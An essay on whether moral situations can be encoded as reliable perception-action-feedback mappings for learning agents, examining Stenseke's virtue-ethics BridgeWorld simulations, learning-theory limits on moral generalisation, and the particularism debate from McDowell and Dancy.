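# Whether ethical situations can be encoded as perception, action and feedback mappings for learning agents

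## What the claim says and which questions it raises

Machine ethics, a field between moral philosophy and computer science, studies how to build ethical considerations into machines' decisions. Most of its systems follow one of two moral theories or a mixture of them: deontological systems use rules that forbid or require certain acts, while consequentialist systems estimate the results of each option and choose the one with the best results. A smaller body of work starts from virtue ethics, the tradition of Aristotle in the West and Confucius in the East, which puts the character of the person acting ahead of both rules and results. Virtue ethics appeals to engineers partly because it holds that good character comes from practice, and much modern software also improves through practice.

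An agent that learns in this way has to take in a situation, recognise which virtue or value is at stake, act, register what followed, and receive feedback that changes the right part of it. If one connection between these steps is wrong, the agent may steadily learn the wrong thing. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2022) acknowledged that he had assumed these connections when building his agents, and that they may be far harder to establish in the real world. Stating his assumption exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning and virtue ethics.

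### Learning from reward

A learning agent is a system that changes how it acts in response to data or feedback. Stenseke's formal model comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the environment is in some state, which is the model's description of how things are. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less information than the full state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for that step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on states or observations, and learning means changing the policy to accumulate more reward over time.

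The simplest version is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes the full state. Stenseke writes it as ⟨S, A, Φ, P, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. Φₐ(s, s′) is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and Pₐ(s, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, an agent can keep a promise it made last week only if its present state includes that promise.

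What the agent tries to make large is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The return is the reward at the present step, plus the next reward multiplied by γ, plus the one after that multiplied by γ twice, and so on. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, which counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 the agent pursues only its immediate reward. The choice of γ can matter morally. Suppose a lie brings a reward of 1 now and a loss of 10 five steps later, when trust is lost. With γ = 0.5 the discounted loss is about 0.3, so the lie produces a net gain, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is about 9.5 and the lie produces a net loss.

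Real agents seldom observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and the probability of receiving each one in each state. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door. Many places in the maze may look like that, and each may call for a different move. The standard solution is for the agent to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and update it with every observation. Calculating the exact belief state and the best policy for it takes so much computation that Murphy calls it "wildly intractable", so working systems use approximations.

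Policies and reward functions are both mappings. A mapping assigns to each input one output, or one probability distribution over outputs.

### Virtue in people and in software

A virtue is a stable, praiseworthy disposition to perceive, feel and act in certain ways. Someone who returns a lost wallet because the owner is watching does the right thing but hasn't yet shown honesty, because an honest person would return it even if no one were watching. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) treat virtues as dispositions of an agent's whole policy, which should persist when incentives, partners or contexts change. They would therefore test an agent by changing these conditions as well as by adding up its rewards.

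Phronesis, or practical wisdom, is the capacity to see what a particular situation requires. Aristotle thought the young could not have it, because it concerns particulars, which people get to know only through experience. Eudaimonia is flourishing, or living well. In versions of virtue ethics centered on eudaimonia, virtues are the traits that help a person flourish. Other versions start from exemplars, people whom others admire and imitate.

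Much of this vocabulary expresses thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act cruel, for example, describes something about what happened and also condemns it. Philosophers disagree about whether the two parts can be separated. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, lists Simon Blackburn and R. M. Hare among those who think so, and Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams among those who do not. If the parts can be separated, an engineer could train a detector for the descriptive part of cruelty and add the evaluation afterwards. Otherwise, there may be no neutral pattern for the detector to find.

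Stenseke turns the theory into software by replacing each idea with something that has a similar function. A virtue becomes an adjustable weight, or a network of weights, that selects actions. Phronesis becomes the learning procedure. Eudaimonia becomes a reward, which he splits into the e-type, the good that the agent pursues, and the e-value, the measured amount of that good the agent has obtained. He acknowledges that this gives up the full depth of the human theory. A courage weight of 0.4, for example, involves no fear and no understanding of danger, so it captures much less than Aristotle meant by courage.

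### The assumption and its companions

Stenseke's general design has six parts. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to a virtue network, which selects an action. The agent carries out the action, and an outcome network classifies the result. A reward system checks whether the e-value rose or fell, and a learning system strengthens or weakens the virtue that produced the action. For example, if the e-type is praise and a bystander thanks the agent for a rescue, the courage network becomes more likely to select a rescue next time.

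After reporting his experiments, Stenseke lists the assumptions behind his design. The first is that "there are accurate mappings between input, virtues, action, outcome, and feedback", and he adds that such mappings can be immensely harder to establish in real applications. His experiments could not test this assumption because they ran in BridgeWorld, a small simulated world where he had fixed the mappings by hand. The assumption covers five links in a loop: input to virtue, virtue to action, action to outcome, outcome to feedback, and feedback back to the virtue that produced the action.

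The MDP notation makes some of these links easy to overlook. It takes states and rewards as given, so somebody must turn the raw scene into a state and the outcome into a number before learning begins. Stenseke points this out and suggests modelling the missing understanding as a POMDP, or training the input and outcome networks on human-labelled examples. Labelling is practical, but it leaves the labellers with the difficulty of agreeing on which scenes call for courage.

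Stenseke lists three other assumptions. One is that the agent deals satisfactorily with conflicts between virtues, as when silence would be compassionate but telling a painful truth would be honest. His simulation avoids the problem by tying each type of input to a single virtue. A year earlier he had thought the problem manageable and had suggested letting the stronger virtue win (a fairness weight of 0.6 beats a selfishness weight of 0.4), ranking the virtues in advance, or training the input network to send each situation to the right virtue. Comparing strengths requires a common scale for quite different virtues. Training the input network to choose makes the outcome depend entirely on how it maps inputs to virtues, so the agent can resolve a conflict no better than it interprets the situation.

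Stenseke also assumes that a virtue is a mean between two extremes. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness, and he represents it by a number from −1 to +1. He allows that some values, perhaps honesty, may simply be good, and that others may balance more than two extremes. Finally, he assumes that a designer can write moral goods down as an e-type and measure them as an e-value, which he had called a "rather strong assumption" in 2021. Ghasemi and Crowley have a related worry that a single reward number can obscure trade-offs among the values it combines. They recommend keeping a separate number for each value, but leave open whether a learning agent must eventually combine them.

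### Existence, format and learning

Someone who doubts that accurate mappings are available may be raising any of three questions. The existence question is whether a correct mapping exists. The format question is whether the agent's format (its inputs, outputs and internal structure) can represent that mapping. The learning question is whether the available data can distinguish it from the other mappings the format can represent.

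Answering no to the existence question would be drastic. That answer would follow, for instance, if two situations could be identical in every non-moral respect and still differ in what is right, but the thesis of supervenience rules this out. Disagreement among people is not enough to show that no mapping exists. Nor is a tie between two equally good acts, because a mapping may assign them equal probabilities.

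A correct mapping can exist that a particular agent cannot represent. Suppose a resident of a care home sometimes wants her bedroom door open and sometimes wants it shut, and a robot should move the door exactly when its position differs from her wish. The right action is always clear. Suppose also that the robot has the simplest virtue Stenseke describes, a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and acts if the total is above zero. Let x₁ be 1 if the door is open and x₂ be 1 if she wants it open; otherwise each is 0. The robot should do nothing when both are 0, so b must be at most 0. It should act when only one of them is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must each be above 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But then the robot also acts when both inputs are 1, and shuts a door she wants open. No choice of weights avoids this mistake.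 A network with another layer can avoid it, which is Stenseke's general reason for using deeper networks in harder cases. The thesis of uncodifiability, that no set of general principles captures what a virtuous person knows, is likewise primarily a claim about one format, since a network need not store principles.

A suitable format does not settle the learning question either. Suppose the robot now has a large network and 5,000 records of residents who asked it to leave the room. In every record the resident was alert and safe, and leaving was right. Two rules fit all of them: leave whenever a resident asks, and leave when an alert resident asks. The rules differ when a man who has just hit his head confusedly tells the robot to go away. The network can represent either rule, and more records of the same kind would not favour one over the other. Which one it learns depends on details of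 the training method that nobody chose with such a case in mind.

Some current work leaves nearly all of this to the learner. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained on a "constitution" of ten articles about virtue with a model whose constitution was little more than the instruction to be virtuous. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of that instruction and picked one at random for each round of critique and revision of the model's answers. None of the paraphrases describes what a virtuous action looks like, so the process had to draw on whatever concept of virtue the model already held. Whether such a model acts well depends on the learning question, whether its earlier data had singled out a good enough concept.

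### A resident pockets her tablet

An everyday example makes the five links easier to follow. A care-home robot on its evening medicine round gives a resident a blood pressure tablet. She drinks some water but slips the tablet into her pocket, and the robot's camera records the movement. She may have forgotten what the tablet is for, be saving it to take with food, or have decided, as a competent adult may, to do without it because it makes her dizzy. The robot could say nothing, ask her about it, remind her, or tell the nurse. It can learn to handle such situations well only if each link is right.

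- Input to virtue: from the image and its records, the robot has to recognise that she has not taken the tablet, and whether the moment calls chiefly for care for her health, respect for her choice or honesty towards the nurse.
- Virtue to action: it has to find the act that care or respect amounts to here, which might be a quiet question and might be a call to the nurse.
- Action to outcome: it has to register what its act brought about, including whether a question came across to her as concern or as a reprimand.
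- Outcome to feedback: the feedback has to rise and fall with how good that outcome was, which is more than a count of tablets swallowed.
- Feedback to virtue: the credit or blame has to reach the disposition that produced the act, and leave alone those that had no part in it.

An error early in the chain can go uncorrected by every later step. Suppose the robot mistakes the resident's refusal for forgetfulness and reminds her to take her tablet. She swallows it because she dislikes a fuss, the nurse praises the robot, and the praise strengthens the robot's disposition to remind. Every step after the mistake may have worked as its designer intended, but the robot is now a little more likely to press the next resident who has decided to refuse.

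## A simulated world in which every link is written by hand

Stenseke tested his design in 2022 in a simulation called BridgeWorld, for which he wrote down every situation an agent could meet and the virtue each one calls for. An agent there can't misread its situation the way the robot on the medicine round could mistake a refusal for forgetfulness. BridgeWorld is therefore useful for seeing what accurate mappings consist of, what an agent learns once it has them, and how much goes wrong when one of them is slightly inaccurate.

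### The six parts of the agent

The general design is much richer than the version Stenseke simulated. In a robot lifeguard, for example, the input network would have to determine whether a scene calls for any action before choosing a virtue, since somebody waving from the water may be in trouble or greeting a friend. If it chose courage, the courage network would assess the danger and select an act, which might be one movement or a long sequence. The outcome network could use the same perceptual system as the input network, applied to the scene after the act. Its classification would go to the eudaimonic reward system and from there to the phronetic learning system, which would adjust the lifeguard's courage.

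In 2021 Stenseke suggested that feedback might also adjust the input network, because an exceptionally large punishment may mean that this network sent the scene to the wrong virtue. But the size of a punishment is weak evidence of where the error occurred. A lifeguard agent that correctly recognises a drowning swimmer, swims out and arrives too late also receives a very large punishment, and the adjustment would make it less likely to treat the next such scene as one that requires courage.

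A designer must also decide which parts of the agent can change. Searching over every part, including the reward, would take far too much computation, but an agent with no changeable parts can't learn and always applies the same procedure. Stenseke recommends fixing whatever the designer already knows about the domain and leaving the rest to learning. He knew nearly everything about BridgeWorld, so learning changes only three numbers in each agent.

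### Life and death in BridgeWorld

A hundred agents live on a central island where no food grows. Four bridges lead to four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. The program updates the food's location every four days, where a day is one cycle of the simulation. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge, collects 1.25 units of food if the island has any, walks home and eats 1 unit. An agent starves if it has less than 1 unit when it is time to eat. Agents start with 5 units and can store up to 10. Each agent has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the sea on each outward crossing.

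Under these settings, an agent can collect barely more food than it eats. On the day the food moves, no agent knows where it is, so each has a one in four chance of finding it. Even if an agent knew the right island on each of the next three days, it would collect an average of 3.25 × 1.25, or about 4.06 units, over four days in which it eats 4. Stenseke tuned the food value and the risk of falling to balance starvation and drowning.

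Agents can make three requests of each other, and each request has its own virtue.

| Request | Virtue | When the other agent helps | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the food? | Honesty | Tells the truth if honesty is above 0 and it knows the location; lies if honesty is below 0 | None |
| Save me from drowning | Courage | Tries if courage is above the strength of the current | May drown |
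| Give me food | Generosity | Gives if generosity is above 0 | 1.25 units of food |

Each virtue is a number from −1 to +1 that starts at a random value and moves by 0.1 each time the agent receives feedback on a reply. For honesty and generosity, only the sign affects the reply. An agent with a generosity of 0.05 gives to everyone who begs from it, just like an agent with 0.95, and the rules do not make it check its own supplies first. If it holds less than 2.25 units, it gives away 1.25 and starves the same day.

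The program replaces every agent that dies. The replacement gets random virtues in 5% of cases and the average of two other agents' values in the rest. In some runs, Stenseke also let agents copy moral exemplars. The program pairs an agent with another at random, and the agent copies all of the other's virtues if they share an e-type and the other has a higher e-value.

### One rescue

Suppose an agent with a courage of 0.35 hears a call for help. The program has drawn a stream level of 0.2 for this accident, on a scale from −1 (calm) to +1 (deadly). Since 0.35 is above 0.2, the agent attempts a rescue. The program then draws a second number between −1 and +1, and the rescue succeeds if it is above the stream level. If all values are equally likely, the chance of success is (1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.4. If the rescue fails, both agents drown.

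If the first rescue succeeds and the agent receives praise, its courage rises by 0.1 to 0.45. It will now attempt a rescue at a stream level of 0.4, which it would have refused before, even though the chance of success there is only 0.3. The first attempt was already likely to lose more lives on average than staying out. If nobody else helps, staying out leads to one death, while trying leads to an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 deaths. At a stream level of 0.4, that average rises to 1.4.

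A rescuer that fails dies, so it can't learn from the failure. Any agent that has attempted five rescues and is still alive has succeeded five times, so survivors may learn about rescue only from successes. This is an inference from the rules, not a result Stenseke reports. But BridgeWorld shapes its agents by selection as well as by feedback. Drowned agents don't pass on their courage, and newcomers inherit from others, so the population as a whole does respond to failures.

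The same rules determine how much courage is best. About ten of the hundred agents fall in each day. If all agents have the same courage c and somebody is always near enough to hear, the expected number of deaths from falls and failed rescues is 7.5 + 2.5c² a day. At a courage of −1, nobody attempts a rescue and ten die. At +1, somebody always tries, but half the attempts fail and each failure kills two, so ten still die. Deaths are lowest, at 7.5, when courage is 0 and agents attempt a rescue only if the odds are better than even. The best level of courage in BridgeWorld is therefore a mean between two extremes, and Stenseke's choice of scale puts it exactly in the middle.

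### Which agents survived

Stenseke compared seven conditions, running each ten times for 1,000 cycles. In the baseline condition, agents have no e-type and learn nothing, so only inheritance and death change the population. Agents with the selfish e-type gain e-value by ignoring beggars and cries for help, and lose it by responding. Agents with the praise-and-blame e-type gain e-value when others praise them and lose it when others blame them. The third e-type is a hybrid of selfish and selfless. Stenseke ran each of the three e-types with and without exemplars, giving the other six conditions.

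He calculates the death rate by dividing total deaths by the number of cycles and then by 5, a factor he added to make the graphs easier to compare. The last column shows the rate multiplied by 5, which gives the deaths per cycle.

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
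| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise and blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
| Hybrid, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

The selfish agents did worst, as Stenseke expected, since they neither rescue nor share. About ten of their fifteen daily deaths must be drownings that nobody tried to prevent. They did even worse with exemplars, possibly because their reward takes no account of honesty. An agent that copies a successful neighbour also copies how honest it is, so lying could spread through a population by chance. That would also fit the wide variation between runs.

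The hybrid did best, but readers can't tell exactly why. Stenseke introduces three e-types but defines only the selfish one and the praise-and-blame one. In 2021 he described a selfless e-type as a preference for giving resources to others, so the hybrid presumably rewards some mixture of keeping and giving. He doesn't explain how it combines them or how it treats the risk of drowning.

Agents that learned from praise had only about 1.2 fewer deaths per cycle than agents that did not learn. The runs without learning vary so much that this gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Stenseke attributes the small gap to praise encouraging reckless rescues and selfless giving in a ruthless world. Without learning, the most self-sacrificing agents tend to die before they can pass on their values, and in the run he plots, average courage settled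 at −0.45 and average generosity at −0.28. The formula for deaths from falls supports his explanation, since it gives 8 deaths a day for a population with a courage of −0.45 and 10 for one that praise has raised to +1.

Praise has another drawback under these rules. An agent asks where the food is only if its generosity is below 0.5. Praise for giving raises its generosity, and once that passes 0.5, the agent stops asking and has to search at random. Agents receive feedback only on their replies to requests, so the agent was never praised or blamed for asking. Stenseke made both behaviours depend on the same number, so feedback about sharing food also changed how the agent looks for it.

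### Consequentialism or rule-following in disguise

Stenseke anticipates two objections to calling such agents virtuous. A critic might call the model consequentialism with learning added, because outcomes train the virtues. Stenseke replies that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces the act. Another critic might call it deontology, since computers follow rules and "if courage is above the stream level, try to save" looks like one. His answer is that dispositions are for situations in which conditional rules don't apply, and that a large network can behave in ways that aren't rule-following even though each of its nodes follows a rule.

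The reply about consequentialism holds up fairly well in BridgeWorld. No agent counts lives, and only the experimenter sees the death rate. An agent designed to minimise deaths would refuse the rescue at stream level 0.2, which the agent with a courage of 0.35 attempts. But the reward determines what character an agent develops. With the selfish e-type, the same mechanisms produce agents that leave others to drown, and Stenseke himself calls them virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximise their selfish behaviour.

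His reply about rules fits the general design better than the agents he ran, which have three adjustable thresholds and no large network. "If your honesty is above 0 and you know where the food is, tell the truth" is a conditional rule, and learning can change only the number in it. Such rules also cover every situation in BridgeWorld.

Bauer (2020) raised a related challenge, arguing that a utilitarian machine could use conditional rules in place of virtues, and that designers could load it in advance with widely accepted rules such as human rights. Stenseke replied in 2021 that an e-type can also carry agreed values, provided that someone can formalise them, which is one of the assumptions he later listed. He doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior in every respect, and he favours a hybrid of the three theories. He has since become more sceptical of the whole approach. In *The Use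 and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), he argued that machines lack the resources to justify using normative theory at all. The choice of ethical theory matters little for the mappings, because a consequentialist lifeguard and a rule-following one would also need to know that the person waving is drowning.

### What the designer supplied

Almost everything that would be hard on a real beach was in place before the first agent crossed a bridge.

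- Input to virtue: a cry for help always goes to courage, a question about food to honesty and begging to generosity. No cry is ambiguous, and two virtues never compete for the same request.
- Virtue to action: each virtue chooses between two ready-made replies, such as "help" and "ignore". "Lie" always gives the wrong island, even if the liar doesn't know where the food is. A person in that position would sometimes name the right island by accident, so the lie depends on information that only the program has.
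- Action to outcome: the program calculates who drowned and who ate, and the agent never misperceives the result.
- Outcome to feedback: praise arrives already labelled as praise. For selfish agents, the act alone fixes the reward, since any rescue attempt lowers e-value whether or not it succeeds. The outcome network has nothing left to interpret.
- Feedback to virtue: every reply comes from exactly one virtue, so the program always knows which number to adjust.

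Even so, two of the printed rules appear to run backwards. One concerns begging. An agent begs if its "beg factor" is above 0.2, and Stenseke prints the formula as

BF = (1 − R/MR) × (generosity + 1)/2

where R is the agent's food reserve and MR the maximum of 10. He explains that hungrier and more selfish agents beg more. The first bracket does rise with hunger, but the second rises with generosity. Take two agents with 2 units left. One with a generosity of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and begs, while one with −0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and goes hungry without asking. Replacing (generosity + 1) with (1 − generosity) would match the explanation. The error may be only in the printed formula. If the program contains it too, the most selfish agents never begged, and the death rates reflect a different world from the one in the text.

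The learning rule has a similar problem with courage. When e-value rises, a positive weight goes up and a negative weight goes down; when e-value falls, the opposite happens. This works for honesty and generosity, because the sign of the weight decides the reply. But the decision to attempt a rescue also depends on the current. An agent with a courage of −0.5 will go in at a stream level of −0.7, where it has an 85% chance of success. If it survives and receives praise, its weight drops to −0.6. It will now refuse to go in at −0.55, where it would have tried before, so praise for a rescue has made it less willing to rescue. Blame can also have the wrong effect. If an agent at 0.35 refuses to enter a current of 0.6 and others blame it for staying out, it drops to 0.25 and becomes less willing to go in. As printed, the rule adjusts the right virtue in these cases but in the wrong direction.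 Stenseke does include the act among the inputs to the learning function, so his program may handle them correctly.

Stenseke had complete control of a world with three requests and six replies, yet two of the connections written in the paper don't match his description of them. Neither mismatch would be easy to notice from the death rates.

Other simulations also rely on labels that people have supplied. *Ethics, Prosperity, and Society* (2020) combined virtue ethics and utilitarianism in a simulated society two years before BridgeWorld, and its agents could donate to others or steal from them. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) describes an agent that plays an immigration officer with a family. The agent doesn't understand immigration, family, compassion or food, and the paper argues that it doesn't need to, because the story is there to help people interpret its numbers. Ghasemi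 and Crowley discuss an experiment in a similar game in which the designers specified how often an agent should take the "honest" action and penalised it for departing from that frequency. The larger the penalty, the closer the agent came to the target. The experiment shows that a designer can make an agent tend towards an action already labelled honest, but the agent didn't have to work out which action that was.

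BridgeWorld gives some evidence of how much the feedback link matters. Stenseke changed only the feedback between the selfish and hybrid conditions, and deaths fell from 15.2 to 9.2 a cycle. The praise-and-blame agents received clear, immediate and correctly labelled feedback, but it could still reward too much courage, and they did little better than agents that learned nothing.

Every agent in a run had the same e-type, and the results of these comparisons depend on that. Stenseke expects freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) studied mixed populations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner, although both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Agents could choose their partners, and some types of moral agent steered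 selfish ones towards cooperation. Agents may therefore learn different habits from the same reward, depending on which other agents they meet. Stenseke also acknowledges that measuring success by a low death rate can hide failures of equality, freedom, respect or justice, and he suggests having people judge the agents where such values are at stake.

An experimenter could also use BridgeWorld to test the assumption about mappings more directly by damaging the links on purpose. For example, they could send one in ten cries for help to generosity instead of courage, or make agents mistake some blame for praise, and measure how quickly deaths rise. Stenseke reports no runs like these. They would show how accurate a mapping has to be before learning from it does more good than harm, although an engineer would still have to find out whether a real lifeguard robot could reach that accuracy.

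## Whether moral verdicts follow from the facts in a learnable way

BridgeWorld's agents could learn because a few short rules fixed which virtue each request called for and what each reply would do. Nobody has written such rules for the real world, so engineers have to hope that agents can learn them from examples. This requires that the moral verdict on a situation depend on the facts, and simply enough that an agent can learn the dependence from a limited number of examples. Most philosophers accept that verdicts depend on the facts, but they have argued for decades about how simple the dependence is.

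### From facts to verdicts

Moral verdicts supervene on the non-moral facts, which means that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. If one nurse was wrong to open a patient's letters and another was not, something else must differ between the cases, such as whether the patient had asked for the letters to be opened. The same complete non-moral description can therefore never go with two different verdicts, so there is a function from such descriptions to verdicts.

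The description of the facts has to be complete, as an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) shows. We learn that somebody broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge the act right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again. Our judgment changed because we learned more about the same act. A robot never has the complete description, so two scenes that look identical to its camera may call for different acts.

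Supervenience also doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such "supervenience functions" are not moral principles. They contain much irrelevant information, may consist of an enormous number of alternatives joined by "or", and don't explain why anything is right or wrong. In the worst case, the function would just be a list of complete situations with a verdict for each. No two real situations are alike in every respect, so an agent that memorised part of this list would never encounter a memorised situation again.

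A single function can represent moral dilemmas, in which every option may be wrong, if its outputs are rich enough. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) allows that people sometimes can only make the best of a bad job, and that a question about what to do may have more than one right answer. To represent these possibilities, the function could return a set of permissible acts, for example, or indicate that every option leaves something to regret. A data set that lists one correct act for each case can't record this information.

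Relativists hold that moral verdicts depend on the standards of a culture or a person. On this view, the function from facts to verdicts either takes those standards as an extra input or differs for each outlook. McDowell points out that even people who think no outlook is objectively correct will want it to be an objective matter whether a teacher has passed on a particular outlook. A relativist can therefore still ask whether a robot has learned the outlook of the care home where it works.

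Disagreement does more harm when a designer pools judgments from many people. Suppose half of them say it was wrong for a robot to tell a resident's daughter that her father had been falling. If the case is labelled "50% wrong", the robot can't tell why people disagreed, and what it should do depends on the reason. The labellers may come from two communities with different views about privacy in families, in which case the robot should follow the local view. They may share an outlook but find the case nearly a tie, and then the robot may do either. Or some may have assumed that the resident had asked the robot to keep quiet, in which case it should find out what he said.

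### Thirty features and ten thousand cases

Whether an agent can learn moral verdicts from examples depends heavily on the form of the function that maps facts to verdicts. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features cover everything that matters morally in a care home, such as whether a resident is awake, whether she is in pain and whether she has asked to be alone. These features have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. Someone who judged one every second without a break would need 34 years to judge them all. A data set of 10,000 different labelled cases covers less than 0.001% of them.

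If any function from cases to verdicts might be the correct one, a learner can't infer anything about new cases from the labeled ones. For every function that fits the labels and classifies a new case as right, another differs only in classifying that case as wrong. The learner can generalize only by ruling out most functions in advance, and the functions that remain must include one that is at least roughly correct about morality.

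One possible restriction is that each feature has a stable weight, as in the perceptron that failed at the bedroom door. Pain would then always count in favour of calling the nurse, and always by the same amount. The learner has only 31 numbers to find, which are the 30 weights and the constant. Fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ rules of this kind differ from one another in any verdict, which is a tiny fraction of the unrestricted functions. A standard result in learning theory says that if a learner finds one of H possible rules that fits m randomly drawn cases, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

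(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m

With H = 2⁹⁰⁰, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a limit of about 0.063. So if a stable-weight rule fits all 10,000 cases, it will, with 95% confidence, misjudge no more than about 6% of new ones. For unrestricted functions the limit is above 70,000, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A parity rule is much harder to learn. Under this rule, an act is right if an odd number of the relevant features are present. The robot at the bedroom door faced a parity rule with two features. With 30 features, most ordinary learning methods fail. Each feature is present in half of the right cases and half of the wrong ones, so no single feature helps predict the verdict. Similar cases are also a bad guide, because two cases that differ in just one relevant feature always have opposite verdicts. If one feature is hidden and is as likely to be present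 as absent, an agent that observes the other 29 still has to guess the verdict.

A parity rule is nevertheless very short. A learner designed to look for one could usually identify the relevant features from slightly more than 30 correctly labelled cases by treating each case as an equation. But it would need very reliable labels. If people mislabel one case in ten, the chance that 30 cases contain no mistake is only about 4%.

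Real morality probably lies somewhere between these extremes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to moral principles are common and exceptions to exceptions not unusual. In the broken promise example, saving a life is an exception to the rule against breaking promises, and causing more deaths is an exception to that exception. If features affect one another only in pairs and groups of three, the learner needs 4,526 numbers: a constant and a weight for each of the 30 features, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Ten thousand cases might be enough to estimate many of them. How much a learner can infer from those cases therefore depends on how often one feature changes the significance of another, which is close to what philosophers dispute when they argue about moral principles.

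### McDowell on why rules run out

McDowell describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. He counts this sensitivity as knowledge and considers whether anyone could write it down. If so, we could reconstruct every good decision as a deduction from a general principle and a fact about the situation. For example, "Always comfort a friend in trouble" and "My friend Ann is in trouble" would give "Comfort Ann".

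He thinks no such code can fully capture a reasonably adult moral outlook. Like Aristotle, he holds that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. However carefully somebody writes the rules, cases will come up in which applying them mechanically strikes the writer as wrong, even though the writer hasn't changed their mind. For example, a care home might forbid staff to read residents' letters, and then admit a blind resident who wants her son's letters read to her.

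McDowell rejects the objection that anyone who judges consistently must be following some formula, even if they can't state it. He considers this a prejudice about rationality and answers it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. He gets every number right up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. His earlier answers fit what we meant by "add 2", but they also fit whatever rule he was following. The same is true of anyone's answers, because they cover only a finite part of an endless series. If we explain correct answers by a mental mechanism that holds the whole rule, we assume more than the answers show.

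McDowell thinks we are right to expect someone adding 2 to write 1002 after 1000. He thinks our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, along with shared interests, feelings and ways of responding. Wittgenstein called this background a form of life. If arithmetic depends on it, then the fact that ethics depends on it too doesn't show that moral judgments are inconsistent. A person may have nothing left to say in a hard case except "Don't you see?" and may still go on in the same way from one moral case to the next without a formula.

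McDowell's argument depends mostly on the claim that every moral code will fail in some cases, but he does little to prove it, saying only that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". The many codes that have failed support him, but all of them were short enough for people to write. His point about "add 2" applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such arguments would make particularism, the view that judgment can't be reduced to principles, true wherever people apply concepts. Yet a calculator continues the series correctly without sharing anyone's feelings or interests. If our dependence on a form of life doesn't prevent a machine from adding correctly, that dependence alone can't prevent a machine from giving correct moral verdicts.

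McDowell acknowledges that mathematics has no hard cases, whereas in ethics people only partly share their ways of responding. An engineer can check a calculator's answers against sums that everybody accepts, but has no accepted answers to check against in moral cases where thoughtful people disagree.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's case for particularism begins with the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a remark's being funny is normally a reason to make it, provided the audience will appreciate it. The humour may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an even stronger reason if the mood is unduly sombre. Dancy thinks any reason could in principle change in this way, including those that happen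 never to do so.

Particularists then have to show that nobody can list the conditions under which reasons change. According to *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007), they claim that no finite statement captures when a feature becomes a reason or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. They conclude that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for every moral truth.

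Some philosophers reject the holism. They count the humour, the willing audience and the absence of offence as parts of one larger reason, which always counts in favour of making the remark. This keeps reasons constant but makes each one so specific that it may seldom recur, and a learner would get few chances to see it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons. If humour matters only because people enjoy it, for instance, a change in the value of humour needn't mean a change in the value of enjoyment. Crisp also finds it hard to see some principles as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

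A generalist, who thinks morality rests on principles, can also accept holism and deny that it leads to particularism. For example, under the rule that a resident's request to be alone is a reason to leave unless she is hurt or confused, the request is a reason in some cases and not in others, as Dancy says, but one sentence covers them all. The parity rule is a more extreme example, since every relevant feature can count either way and the rule still fits in a sentence. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge find the same structure in Kant, for whom the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law.

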